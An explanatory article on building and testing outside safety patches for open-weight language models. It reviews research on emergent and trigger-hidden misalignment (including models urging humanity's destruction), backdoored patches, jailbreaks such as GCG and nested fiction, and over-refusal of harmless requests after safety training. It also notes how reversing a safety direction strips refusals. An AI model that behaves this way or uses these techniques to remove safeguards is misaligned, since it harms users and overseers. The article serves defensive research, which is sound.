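Here θ is the list of weights, L measures how far the answers are from the desired ones, ∇L is the rate at which L changes with each weight, and η sets the size of the step. Nobody has to know what any weight does, so someone with good examples and a rented computer can use this method to change a model that its own developer doesn't understand.

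The patcher doesn't find out what else the training changed. The one-byte patch has an effect only when the game reaches that comparison, and a reviewer can look up every part of the program that leads there. Large game patches cause surprises too, but programmers can usually trace them. In most language models, nearly every weight helps to compute every token, so a change made to stop dangerous medical advice could also affect the model's answers about cooking or tax.

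Even the intended change may work on fewer requests than it seems to. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, had AI models write six tasks directly into the weights of weaker models. The edited models were generally as accurate as models fine-tuned on the same examples, but they got worse when the wording of the request changed. A patcher can find such failures only by testing the patched model on many requests outside those examples.

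Outsiders don't have the weights of a hosted model. Their position is more like that of someone hacking a website, who, as Yona's notes explain, can't see the program on the server and has to learn about it from its responses. An error caused by a stray punctuation mark, for instance, may show that the site passes user input to a database. Researchers can study a hosted model in much the same way and may be able to document exactly which questions lead to dangerous answers, but they can't patch the model without its weights.

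## How can an outsider build a safety patch for a model?

An outsider who can't change a model's weights may still be able to check its inputs and outputs. Someone who has the weights can also put learned numbers in front of the input, attach an adapter or retrain the whole model.

| Method | What the outsider needs | On a hosted model | If the provider shuts the model down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model or written instructions | Control of the application people use | Works | Can move to a replacement model |
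| Learned prefix | The weights | Doesn't work | Useless |
| Adapter | The weights | Only through the provider's fine-tuning service | Useless |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | The weights and a lot of memory | Only through the provider's fine-tuning service | Useless, but the training examples can help patch another model |

All four methods keep working on an open-weight model after its developer loses interest.

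### Safeguards around the model

Meta's Llama Guard 3, which anyone can download, is a language model with 8 billion weights. It labels requests and answers as safe or unsafe, and the application shows only the answers labeled safe. A company that built a health app on a hosted model can add a guard model this way, but someone chatting on the provider's own website can't.

DeepSeek's assessment of its own R1 model suggests that such safeguards matter. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about level with a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and as "superior" with DeepSeek's risk control system added. Although these ratings are the company's own, anyone who runs the weights without that system should probably expect the lower level of safety.

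Guards also make mistakes in both directions. Suppose that 1,000 of an app's million daily requests are dangerous, and that a guard catches 90% of those while wrongly blocking 2% of the rest. It stops 900 dangerous requests and about 20,000 harmless ones. (These figures are invented, but harmless requests usually outnumber dangerous ones by a lot, so even a low rate of false alarms adds up.)

A simpler safeguard is to put an instruction in front of every request. Arif and colleagues tried this as a comparison for their patch, using short instructions such as "Generate safe responses." On 320 dangerous requests, the share of harmful answers fell from 68% to 28% for a version of Llama-3, but only from 70% to 57% for a version of Mistral. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training, succeeded every time with or without the instruction.

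Other safeguards of this kind stop some attacks and miss others. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety*, tested several on a version of Llama-3 whose safety training had worn off. The GCG attack, which adds a string of odd-looking characters to the request, worked 74% of the time, but a filter that rejects improbable text stopped it completely. The same filter did nothing against three other attacks, including one that places the request inside layers of fiction and worked 98% of the time.

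### A learned prefix

A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. In Llama-2-7B, each embedding has 4,096 numbers. A written instruction can use only the embeddings of real tokens. Arif and colleagues instead put 50 invented embeddings in front of the input and used training to find values that made the model's answers safer. The patch contains

50 × 4,096 = 204,800 numbers,

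which is about 0.003% of the model's 6.7 billion weights. The file takes up 4.71 megabytes, compared to 13 gigabytes for the model, and none of the original weights change. To remove the patch, the user simply stops adding it to the input.

The patch copies the behaviour of a reference model. Its training has two stages. In the first, the reference model answers a set of prompts, and training makes the patched model more likely to write the same answers. If P is the patch, x the prompt and y₁, y₂, … the tokens of the reference model's answer, the loss is

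L₁(P) = −Σ log p(yₜ | P, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the patched model gives to the next token of that answer. A token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one with a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.11. The algorithm works as in ordinary fine-tuning, but it changes only the 204,800 numbers in the patch.

The second stage uses a method called direct preference optimisation. For each prompt, the researchers paired a safe answer from the reference model (s) with a harmful answer from the unpatched model (h). They then measured how far the patch had shifted the model towards the safe answer:

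r = log [p(s | P, x) / p(s | x)] − log [p(h | P, x) / p(h | x)]

L₂(P) = −average of log σ(βr)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), and β is a setting that was 0.1 in the main experiments. A patch that changed nothing would have r = 0 and a loss of 0.69. A patch that made the safe answer 100 times more likely and the harmful answer 100 times less likely would have an r of about 9.2 and a loss of about 0.34.

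Both stages were necessary. After the first alone, the model wrote fluently but was nearly as toxic as before. The second alone reduced toxicity but badly damaged the writing. Starting from the embeddings of a real safety instruction instead of random values also raised the share of toxicity prompts that produced no toxic answer from 34% to 82%.

The researchers also threw out weak examples. For the toxicity patch, they kept a pair only if its two answers were at least 0.3 apart on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1 and the "safe" answer scored no more than 0.5. Training used only 1,079 examples in total and took less than two hours, so one person with a rented computer could afford it.

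An outsider needs the weights of the model being patched, because training the patch requires calculating how each number in it affects the output. The paper calls the method suitable for "black-box" access, but for an outsider this is true only of the reference model, which just has to supply text. Ordinary hosted models also accept only text, so an outsider cannot send them an invented embedding.

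### What the prefix achieved

On Llama-2-7B, the prefix patch lowered the average toxicity of the worst answer to each prompt from 0.78 to 0.24, a reduction of 69%. A much larger adapter, with 40 million parameters, reduced it by 73% but slowed the model by 24%, compared with 2.5% for the prefix. The prefix looks like the better choice for someone distributing repairs to people with old computers.

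The exact size of the improvement is uncertain. Different tables in the paper give the patched Llama-2 a toxic rate (the share of prompts with at least one toxic answer) of 12.5%, 18.3% and 43%. The 18.3% comes from a test with fewer answers per prompt, but the other two figures both come from tests with 25. All three are far below the unpatched model's rate of over 90%, so the patch clearly reduces toxic output.

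The patch for refusing dangerous requests cut the share of harmful answers from about 70% to zero on Gemma, Mistral and Llama-3, and it stopped every jailbreak the researchers tried. However, they used Llama Guard 3 both to choose the training examples and to mark the results, so the patch may partly have learned to produce answers that Llama Guard 3 rates as safe. They also created the fault themselves, by training the models on ordinary instructions until the models became too compliant. They measured only harmful answers and fluency for this patch, so the results don't show whether it also refuses harmless requests.

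A third kind of patch was meant to reduce gender bias. It cut the share of sentences with gendered words from 31% to zero for Vicuna-7B, but the printed examples suggest it did so partly by giving everyone the same personality, which would be a poor repair. Given one prompt about a friend who likes grey and another about a friend who likes collecting, the patched model wrote nearly the same thing both times, describing a friend who was "very social and outgoing" and enjoyed travelling.

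The toxicity patch lowered the Llama models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by less than one point. But the multilingual model Aya-23's score fell from 49.4% to 44.0%, and its toxicity also fell the most.

### Combining two patches

An abandoned model will have more than one fault. Arif and colleagues tried several ways of combining the toxicity and bias patches on Llama-2-7B:

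| Patch | Toxic rate | Explicit gender bias (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.66 |
| Toxicity patch only | 43% | 0.70 |
| Average of the two patches | 100% | 0.60 |
| Second patch stacked on the first | 83% | 0.15 |
| One patch trained on toxicity, then on bias | 58% | 0.03 |

Averaging the numbers in the two patches eliminated the toxicity repair. To stack the patches, the researchers froze the toxicity patch, trained 50 more embeddings on bias, and used all 100 together. They also tried training the same 50 embeddings on one task and then the other. This sequential training worked best, but it still lost some of the protection against toxic answers.

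The usual way to prevent such forgetting is to mix old examples into the new training. For the sequential result in the table, toxicity examples made up half of the second round. The toxic rate was 58% with or without them, so they don't seem to have protected the first repair, although the model wrote more fluently with them.

Adding a third patch, for refusing dangerous requests, raised the toxic rate to 85% with sequential training and 93% with stacking. With all three patches averaged, the model handled only 8% of dangerous requests safely, compared to 10% with no patch.

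The paper's conclusion is more favourable than these results. It states that "simple concatenation composes specialists into multi-risk patches", but in the stacking experiments the earlier repair mostly disappeared. The appendix does report that none of the strategies could preserve all the earlier repairs.

A Windows user can run many of 0patch's fixes at once because each one changes its own small piece of code, but every number in a learned prefix can affect every answer. Each time someone found a new fault, an outside maintainer would probably have to train a new patch on all the known faults and repeat all the tests.

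### Adapters that strengthen a safety signal

Adapters change what happens inside the model's layers. The most common kind, LoRA, stores the change to a table of weights W as the product of two narrow tables:

ΔW = BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the adapter needs only 131,072 numbers for W. The large adapter in the toxicity comparison was of this kind.

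Several research groups have built patches for a common situation in which a developer releases a model with safety training, somebody else fine-tunes it for another purpose, and the safety training weakens. The developer's version (the "aligned original") is still available, so a patcher can use it to work out what the fine-tuned model has lost.

SafetyLock, the method that Zhu and colleagues were proposing, does this with attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between tokens. The researchers fed the aligned original pairs of safe and unsafe answers, and found the heads whose activations best distinguished the two. In Llama-3-8B they chose 24. For each head, they subtracted the average activation for unsafe answers from the average for safe ones, which gave a direction θ. While the fine-tuned model runs, SafetyLock adds

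ασθ

to the head's output, where σ measures how much the activations normally vary along θ, and α sets the strength. In a version of Llama-3-8B that the researchers had trained on harmful examples, this cut the rate of seriously harmful answers from 70% to 3.3%. In a similar check on ordinary requests, the model still gave normal answers to 98.1% of them, down from 99.4%.

SafetyLock adds the same amount for every request, whether someone asks about nerve gas or cake. A patcher can therefore store that amount permanently in the model as a constant, but adding it every time could also push the model towards refusing everything.

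*Safety Direction Adapter*, by Chansu Han and Takeshi Takahashi, describes an adapter whose effect depends on the request. They gave the aligned original thousands of harmful and harmless prompts and recorded its activations just before it began to answer. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one, and scaling the result to length 1, gives a direction v. Roughly speaking, v is how the model represents "this request is dangerous". The adapter then changes a table of weights by

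ΔW = λv(vᵀW)

Suppose a layer of the aligned original produces an output that measures 2 along v. With λ = 0.2, the patched layer produces 2.4 along v and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged, so the signal that normally triggers a refusal is 20% stronger. In their main version, Han and Takahashi calculated a separate direction for each layer, stored the resulting changes, and added the same changes to every fine-tuned model in the family. Finding the directions took a minute or two on one older graphics card and required no training.

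People can also use the same formula to disable a model's safeguards. Setting λ to −1 removes everything the layer writes along v, and other researchers have used such edits to stop models from refusing requests. Han and Takahashi therefore plan to review how people might misuse their adapters before releasing them in stages.

### Testing the adapter on other people's models

Most patching studies create the damaged models themselves. Han and Takahashi chose theirs from Hugging Face, a website where people share models. The main test covered eight models related to Llama-3.2-1B and four related to Qwen3-1.7B, including some that people had deliberately made unsafe. The researchers used 15 public benchmarks with 12,538 prompts in total, keeping about 60% of the prompts for finding directions and the rest for testing. Higher scores are better throughout this table:

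| Score out of 100 | Llama original | Llama fine-tunes | Llama patched | Qwen original | Qwen fine-tunes | Qwen patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting harmful requests | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.3 | 64.0 | 64.7 | 68.2 |
| Resisting cyberattack requests | 61.0 | 56.1 | 59.1 | 62.3 | 60.1 | 69.0 |
| Answering harmless requests | 27.4 | 30.0 | 27.9 | 46.4 | 26.3 | 24.4 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 16.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 | 31.2 | 22.0 | 22.6 |
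| Average | 40.2 | 36.1 | 38.4 | 51.0 | 43.3 | 46.1 |

On average, the Llama fine-tunes had lost 4.2 points and the patch restored 2.3 of them, or about 55%. The Qwen fine-tunes had lost 7.7 points and regained 2.8, or 36%.

These percentages overstate how much the patch repaired, especially for Qwen. Fine-tuning had mainly made the Qwen models worse at answering harmless requests, lowering their score by 20 points, and the patch lowered it by another two. Their average rose because the patch made them better than the original at resisting harmful and cyberattack requests, where they had lost little or nothing. The patch didn't restore the original Qwen's behavior, but it could still be useful to someone who mainly cared about misuse.

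The averages also don't show that three of the eight Llama models got worse overall with the patch, by 1.1 to 2.0 points. On four larger models from the Llama-3.1-8B family, the average gain was only 0.6 points. On four from the Qwen3.5-27B family, the average fell by 0.4 points because a 7.6-point drop in answering harmless requests outweighed the safety gains.

Some of this may be fixable. The harmless prompts that Han and Takahashi used to find v included the kind that models often refuse by mistake, so subtracting them may have made the patched models less likely to answer such prompts. When the researchers used ordinary instructions instead, one of the three Llama models that had got worse gained 0.5 points rather than losing 1.8.

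All these numbers are rough, because the three language models that marked the answers were unanimous on only 22.4% of them. Using one judge instead of the majority could turn a measured safety gain into a loss. The researchers also didn't test whether the patched models could withstand an attacker who keeps adjusting the prompt until something works.

### Changing all the weights

RESTA is the simplest method that changes the whole model. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, took the aligned original, θ⁺, and deliberately made a harmful copy of it, θ̃, by training it on 100 dangerous questions with helpful answers. The difference between the two is a "safety vector":

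δ = θ⁺ − θ̃

They then added part of this difference to a fine-tuned model:

θ′ = θ + γδ

The researchers used γ = 0.5. Suppose one weight is 0.50 in the original model and 0.44 in the harmful copy, so the safety vector for that weight is 0.06. If the weight is 0.47 in the fine-tuned model, adding half the vector restores it to 0.50. Real weights won't be restored this exactly, but the method aims to reverse a change by measuring a similar one.

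Developers usually train a model to be safe and helpful at the same time. Subtracting the model as it was before safety training may seem more natural, but the difference would include the changes for both safety and helpfulness.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested versions of Llama-2 that they had fine-tuned for other languages, programming and mathematics. On 550 dangerous questions, the patch cut the fully fine-tuned models' average rate of unsafe answers from 22.2% to 4.7%, close to the original model's 2.2%. It only slightly reduced performance on the tasks the models were fine-tuned for. However, the patch is much larger than a prefix because the safety vector has a number for every weight. Making the vector also requires building a harmful model.

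Han and Takahashi later compared RESTA and SafetyLock with their own method on the eight Llama models. The figures are changes from the unpatched models, in points:

| Method | Harmful requests | Cyberattack requests | Harmless requests | Knowledge and reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyLock | +5.8 | +4.6 | −13.8 | −6.2 | −2.4 |
| RESTA | +5.9 | +2.2 | +1.6 | −0.5 | +2.3 |
| Safety Direction Adapter | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |

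SafetyLock's results look much worse here than in the original paper, perhaps because it applies the same strength of correction to every request. But Han and Takahashi were testing competitors to their own method, at a fixed strength and on a smaller model than any Zhu and colleagues had used. RESTA did as well overall as Han and Takahashi's method and was the only one of the three that didn't increase over-refusal.

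RESTA did badly in another comparison when the models were more heavily damaged. In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on sets of 100, 500 and 1,000 harmful examples. With RESTA applied, the share of safe answers was 99% after training on 100 examples, but 15% after 500 and 8% after 1,000. A safety vector of fixed size apparently can't reverse every level of damage.

The TRACE method deals with this by practising on many degrees of damage. It alternates between two steps, in which θ is the model and φ is an adapter:

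θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), using harmful and ordinary examples

φ ← φ − η∇L(θ + φ), using refusals and ordinary examples

The first step damages the model a little more, and the second trains the adapter to make up for it. The finished adapter restored safe answers to 100% in the three tests where RESTA had scored 99%, 15% and 8%. Scores on summarising conversations, writing database queries and solving maths problems stayed within 1.7 points of the unpatched models', but those tasks don't test whether the model now refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous. Li and colleagues designed TRACE for companies that fine-tune hosted models for customers, so in their setting the provider applies the patch, but an outsider could use the same method on open weights.

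### Retraining DeepSeek's models

Outsiders can also publish a retrained model instead of a separate patch. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues did this in *RealSafe-R1* (2025) with five smaller models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. DeepSeek hadn't abandoned these models, but the researchers worked from the public weights, as they would have to with an abandoned model.

They had noticed that R1 often mentioned the risks of a dangerous request while reasoning about it, and then answered anyway. So they gave R1 dangerous requests along with an instruction to refuse any that were clearly illegal or unethical. They discarded the answers that weren't clear refusals and trained the smaller models on the remaining 15,000. Because R1 had written them, its examples matched the way the smaller models already reasoned. This may be why the score of the largest of these models on a set of maths problems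 barely changed, from 95.9% to 95.7%.

The retrained models resisted dangerous requests much better. Under one jailbreak method, the largest model's harmfulness score fell from 0.73 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. But it also fully answered only 79% of a set of 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, down from 94% before retraining. The model with 7 billion weights dropped from 90% to less than 10% on the same set.

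Zhang and colleagues call this "a slight increase in refusals on safe inputs", but "slight" is hard to accept when the model now refuses most of them. The likely cause is that the training set contained only requests the model should refuse. Adding examples of requests that sound dangerous but deserve an answer would be an obvious improvement and take fairly little effort.

### When there is no safe model to copy

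All the patches so far took their safe behaviour from an existing model. SafetyLock, RESTA and the Safety Direction Adapter need an aligned original, so they suit cases where somebody else damaged the model later. But with an abandoned model, the developer's own version may be the faulty one. Han and Takahashi tried their adapter on the small aligned originals. It made them safer than the developer had, but their average score hardly changed, so they lost about as much on other measures.

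A learned prefix is more flexible, since its reference model can come from another family. When Arif and colleagues patched Llama-2 using answers from a safer version of Aya-23, the toxic rate was 8.3%, compared to 18.3% with answers from a safer Llama-2. An outsider could therefore use almost any good model as the reference. Even a hosted model could work, since the patcher only needs its answers, but it would make sense to save them before the provider shuts the model down. The patched model will probably copy the reference model's bad habits, such as refusing too much.

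RealSafe-R1 shows that a patcher can sometimes work without a safer model if the faulty one already recognises danger. Some evidence suggests that this ability is common. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) studied models that had become less safe after further training in reasoning, medicine or finance. It found that the newer abilities were masking the models' original safety mechanisms, which were still present and could be restored. The largest model tested had 32 billion weights.

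None of this helps much if the model never learned the right answer. If a model recommends a dangerous dose of a common medicine for this reason, it contains no correct dose to recover, and strengthening its tendency to refuse would at best stop it from discussing doses at all. If no available model answers such questions reliably, people have to write the examples.

That is slow but possible. If an expert needs ten minutes per example, the 1,079 examples in the toxicity patch would take about 180 hours, or a little over a month of full-time work. A set as large as RealSafe-R1's would take 2,500 hours. Werner Spahl has probably spent longer than that on *Bloodlines*, but a medical patch would need doctors, and they would have to agree on the answers.

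## How could a patch make a model less safe, and what tests would show it?

Even a patch made from good examples can make a model less safe, because training on a few subjects can change how the model behaves on others. This usually happens by accident, but somebody could also tamper with a patch.

### Harmless training that weakens refusals

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the new examples have nothing to do with safety. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary requests and helpful answers, then gave each model 330 requests that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. After fine-tuning, the share with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5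 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat.

Mixing safety examples into the training helped only partly. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was 21.8% with 250 of them and 22.1% with 1,000, still four times the original rate. Safety also declined more on some subjects, including malware and fraud, than on others.

Newer models have the same problem. For *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026), Cao, Lyu and colleagues made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open-weight models, using five harmless data sets. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. Before fine-tuning, for example, Llama-3.1-8B refused to explain how to rob a bank. After training on 1,600 Alpaca examples, it began planning the robbery, but after the same amount of training on school maths problems it still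 refused.

Most of the damage came from general collections of requests and answers, which weakened refusals in 54 of 63 adapters for the seven main models. Maths problems and medical exam questions mostly didn't weaken refusals, though the maths problems raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety after training on the same maths problems, even in Llama-3.1-8B. The two studies may have used different training settings, but a patcher can't assume that a data set is safe just because it was safe for somebody else.

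A patch that teaches a model correct medicine doses would probably consist of patients' questions and doctors' answers. These would resemble the Alpaca instruction dataset more than an exam, so the patch could correct the doses but also make the model more willing to help someone rob a bank.

The result also depends on chance, because training involves random choices such as the order of the examples. When Cao and colleagues repeated the same recipe on the same model three times, the results differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. Testers therefore have to test the exact file people will install, and test again whenever the patcher rebuilds it.

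The study's results are also encouraging for patches that strengthen an existing safety signal. Cao and colleagues built a simple classifier to separate harmful requests from harmless ones using the original model's activations, then applied it unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, it worked as well as before in all of them. Just before the model began its answer, the gap between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in the versions with weaker refusals, compared to 87% in the others. The information that a request was harmful was still there, but it led to a refusal less often.

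### Emergent misalignment

In a 2025 study, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on bad answers in one narrow area makes a model behave badly in many others.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They trained separate copies of the model on each kind of answer and tested them with 44 questions that might bring out bad behaviour. The wrong answers caused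 broad misalignment in every subject, and the correct ones didn't. When a user asked for ten quick ways to make money, the copy trained on wrong car advice began with "Rob a bank." Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

This is fairly reassuring for an honest patcher with accurate examples. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found the same contrast. After training on bad data, 17% to 35% of answers were misaligned, while good data rarely caused any misalignment. The danger is mistakes in the examples. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and subtly wrong health answers, 25% wrong answers were enough to cause mild misalignment. A team of doctors is unlikely to get a quarter of its answers wrong, but a volunteer who has an AI model write thousands of answers and checks only a few might not notice that many errors.

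Researchers disagree about why the effect occurs. Wang and colleagues think that models learn to imitate many kinds of character during pre-training, and that training on bad answers strengthens the nasty ones. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that it is ordinary generalisation, which changes the answer to a question more the closer that question is to the fine-tuning data. They used the original model's activations to measure this distance for 822 questions from a public chatbot site. Questions farther from the data tended to get less malicious answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data set (−1 would be a perfect prediction). The malice scores were noisy, since the AI judge's marks had a correlation of only 0.60 with a person's. Whichever explanation is right, a patcher with the weights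 can use this distance to check that the test questions include some close to the patch's training data and some far from it.

The most systematic comparison so far is Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They trained eight open-weight models on 13 data sets known to cause the problem, and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour with 3,202 test items. If r is the rate of a behaviour before training and r′ is the rate afterwards, the score is

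Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

so a model that goes from 20% deceptive answers to 60% has used up half of its room to get worse and scores 0.5. The average score ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to size. The Qwen model may not be as robust as it looks, because the adapters reached only part of its unusual architecture. The researchers also trained each combination only once, so some of the differences could be luck.

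Their results also show that a single test score can be misleading. On the eight questions that most earlier studies used, the models trained on insecure code had a misalignment rate of zero, although their discrimination score had worsened by 0.18. Of the many pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours.

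### When a repair only hides the fault

Wang and colleagues also found that emergent misalignment was easy to reverse. After 35 training steps on secure code, only 0.1% of the model's answers were misaligned. An abandoned model with this fault would seem easy to patch.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (*Conditional misalignment*, 2026) found that retraining a misaligned model on good examples can leave part of the fault in place. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The repaired model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions about 0.1% of the time. When they asked it to format its answers like Python code, the rate was 0.41%, compared to zero for a model never trained on the insecure code. That rate is still low, but the standard test would have missed most of the misalignment.

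Mixing good and bad examples from the start of training hid a larger fault. In one experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when someone said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when they said they were bored on a fishing trip.

If a patcher knows what bad data a model learned from, the tests should include questions that resemble that data. With most open-weight models, outsiders would have to guess which questions to try.

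### Tampered patches

Open-weight models often pass through many hands. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that this makes it easier for a single person to introduce harmful behaviour, including behaviour that appears only in response to a secret trigger. A safety patch would be one more step at which this could happen. Ordinary safety tests can miss such triggered behaviour. Qi and colleagues built a model that gave seriously harmful answers to 4.2% of dangerous requests without the trigger and 63.3% with it.

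The SANS volunteers took apart Guilfanov's patch and read it, but nobody can do that with an adapter made of millions of numbers. Looking at a model's activations may help a little. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, an internal signal associated with toxic characters rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the ordinary test still showed no misalignment. But the researchers already knew what kind of fault to look for, and nobody was trying to hide it.

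### What signatures and records can prove

SANS signed the patch it had reviewed and published a checksum, or hash, so that users could recognise the exact file. Someone who patches a model can do the same. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that the hosting company Replicate already identifies its models by their hashes. A digital signature also shows that the holder of a particular secret key approved the file.

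Neither proves that the patch is safe. A dishonest patcher can sign a harmful file, and so can someone who has stolen an honest patcher's key. The signature only shows users whom they are trusting, which is useful if that person or group has a reputation to lose.

A provenance record lists where a patch came from, including the original model, the training examples and the settings. Reviewers can then check the examples for mistakes, which is much easier than reading weights. However, they have to trust the patcher to keep an accurate record, and someone who added harmful examples could leave them out. Rebuilding the patch from the record is a weak check, because even an accurate record can produce very different patches each time it is followed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes methods for tracing a model's origin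 from the weights themselves. It compares these methods to fingerprints in a criminal investigation and warns that people can evade them with some effort.

The record should include a hash of the original model too. The one-byte game patch stopped if the expected byte wasn't there, and a model patch should stop if the weights don't match. People often run compressed copies of a model, and a patch that passed its tests on one version might do worse on another. Abraham and Bucknall found that one company was serving OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in a compressed format, while another didn't disclose its format.

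### How much a clean test proves

If a patch stops a game from crashing when a player opens a chest, it will work every time in the same situation. A language model can give different answers to the same question, and users will ask questions that no tester thought of, so safety tests can only estimate from a sample how often the model will answer unsafely.

Suppose that a patched model gives no harmful answers to 320 dangerous requests, as happened with one of the patches by Arif and colleagues. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of 320 safe answers in a row is (1 − p)³²⁰. The testers want to know how high p could be before such a clean result became unlikely, and the usual cut-off is 5%:

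(1 − p)³²⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/320) ≈ 0.0093

A model that failed 0.93% of the time or more would have had at most a 5% chance of passing, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.9%. At that rate, an app that receives 1,000 dangerous requests a day could still give around nine harmful answers a day.

A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the number of clean trials:

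| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 320 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Even one failure in 3,000 trials raises the limit from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

These figures apply only if the test requests are a random sample of the ones the model will receive. Asking 30 questions 100 times each produces 3,000 answers, but those answers are little evidence of how the model would respond to a 31st question. Tests in English are also little evidence of how it would respond to requests in Swahili.

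The calculation doesn't apply at all to someone who is trying to break the model. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, an attacker who tried 1,000 times would succeed with a probability of

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Real attackers do better than that because they learn from their failures and share what works. Testers can learn more about this risk by having skilled people attack the patched model for a fixed time and reporting how long they took to succeed.

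### A minimum test for a safety patch

A patcher can't test everything, but these five things would catch most of the faults that researchers have found so far:

1. Harmful requests, including common jailbreaks. Some should resemble the patch's training data and others should be very different. The patcher should report each subject separately, since a good average can hide one that got worse. An AI judge can mark most of the answers, but people should read a sample.
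2. Harmless requests, including ones that sound dangerous. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), training a model with 8 billion weights on jailbreaks cut the success rate of one set of attacks from 11.5% to about 3% or less. But the model also went from refusing 4.5% of plain harmless requests to refusing 32% to 36%. A test with only harmful requests would have rated this patch a success.
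3. General ability, such as maths, knowledge and following instructions. Domingues and colleagues treat a drop of more than five points as a warning sign. They also check whether the answers make sense, which turns out to be important. Qwen3-8B's average ability score rose by one point after their fine-tuning, while its share of coherent answers fell by more than 26 points.
4. The same requests and settings before and after the patch. Otherwise the patcher may blame the patch for an old fault, or give it credit for an easier set of questions. If possible, the patcher should also train a comparison patch on the same requests with ordinary answers, to see which changes come from training of any kind.
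5. A way to remove the patch. Someone who replaces all the weights needs to keep the original file. The patcher should remove the patch, repeat part of the test and check that the old behaviour returns.

Using the same requests before and after a patch also makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 1,000 harmless requests before the patch and 55 afterwards. If the two tests used different requests, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about one time in nine, even if the patch had no effect. With the same requests, the patcher can see which answers changed. Perhaps the model now answers 5 requests that it used to refuse, and refuses 20 that it used to answer. If the patch had no effect, changes in each direction would be equally likely. A split at least this uneven would then happen only about once in 250 times, so the patch has almost certainly made over-refusal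 worse.

Running a few thousand requests twice through a small model takes little compute. Most of the expense is in choosing good requests and having people read the answers, and somebody would have to pay for that. A patcher who can test only 300 requests should still publish the results and say that they can't rule out a failure rate of 1%.

### How well do developers document their own updates?

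It would be unfair to demand much more from volunteers than from the companies that made the models. Abraham and Bucknall examined what nine providers of hosted models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, tell the public about changes to their models:

| What the provider does | Providers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Compares the safety of different versions | 6 |
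| Points out safety-related changes in its update notes | 2 |
| Names the exact version it tested | 1 |
| Lets outsiders confirm that the model they are using is the one it tested | 0 |

Most of the providers clearly do serious testing. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4.7, for example, is more than 200 pages. But outsiders can't be sure that a report describes the model they are using. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. Six of the nine providers' terms of use also forbid or may discourage independent testing.

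The study covers only what the providers make public, and they may well keep better records internally. Only one author did the scoring, although the other checked the evidence. The study also leaves out open-weight models that their developers don't host, which are the ones outsiders are most likely to patch.

Volunteers can't match a 200-page report, and it would be unreasonable to expect one for a small adapter. But they can easily publish hashes of the files they tested next to the results, which none of the nine providers does. Because anyone can download the patch and the original weights, anyone can then repeat the test on exactly the same model.

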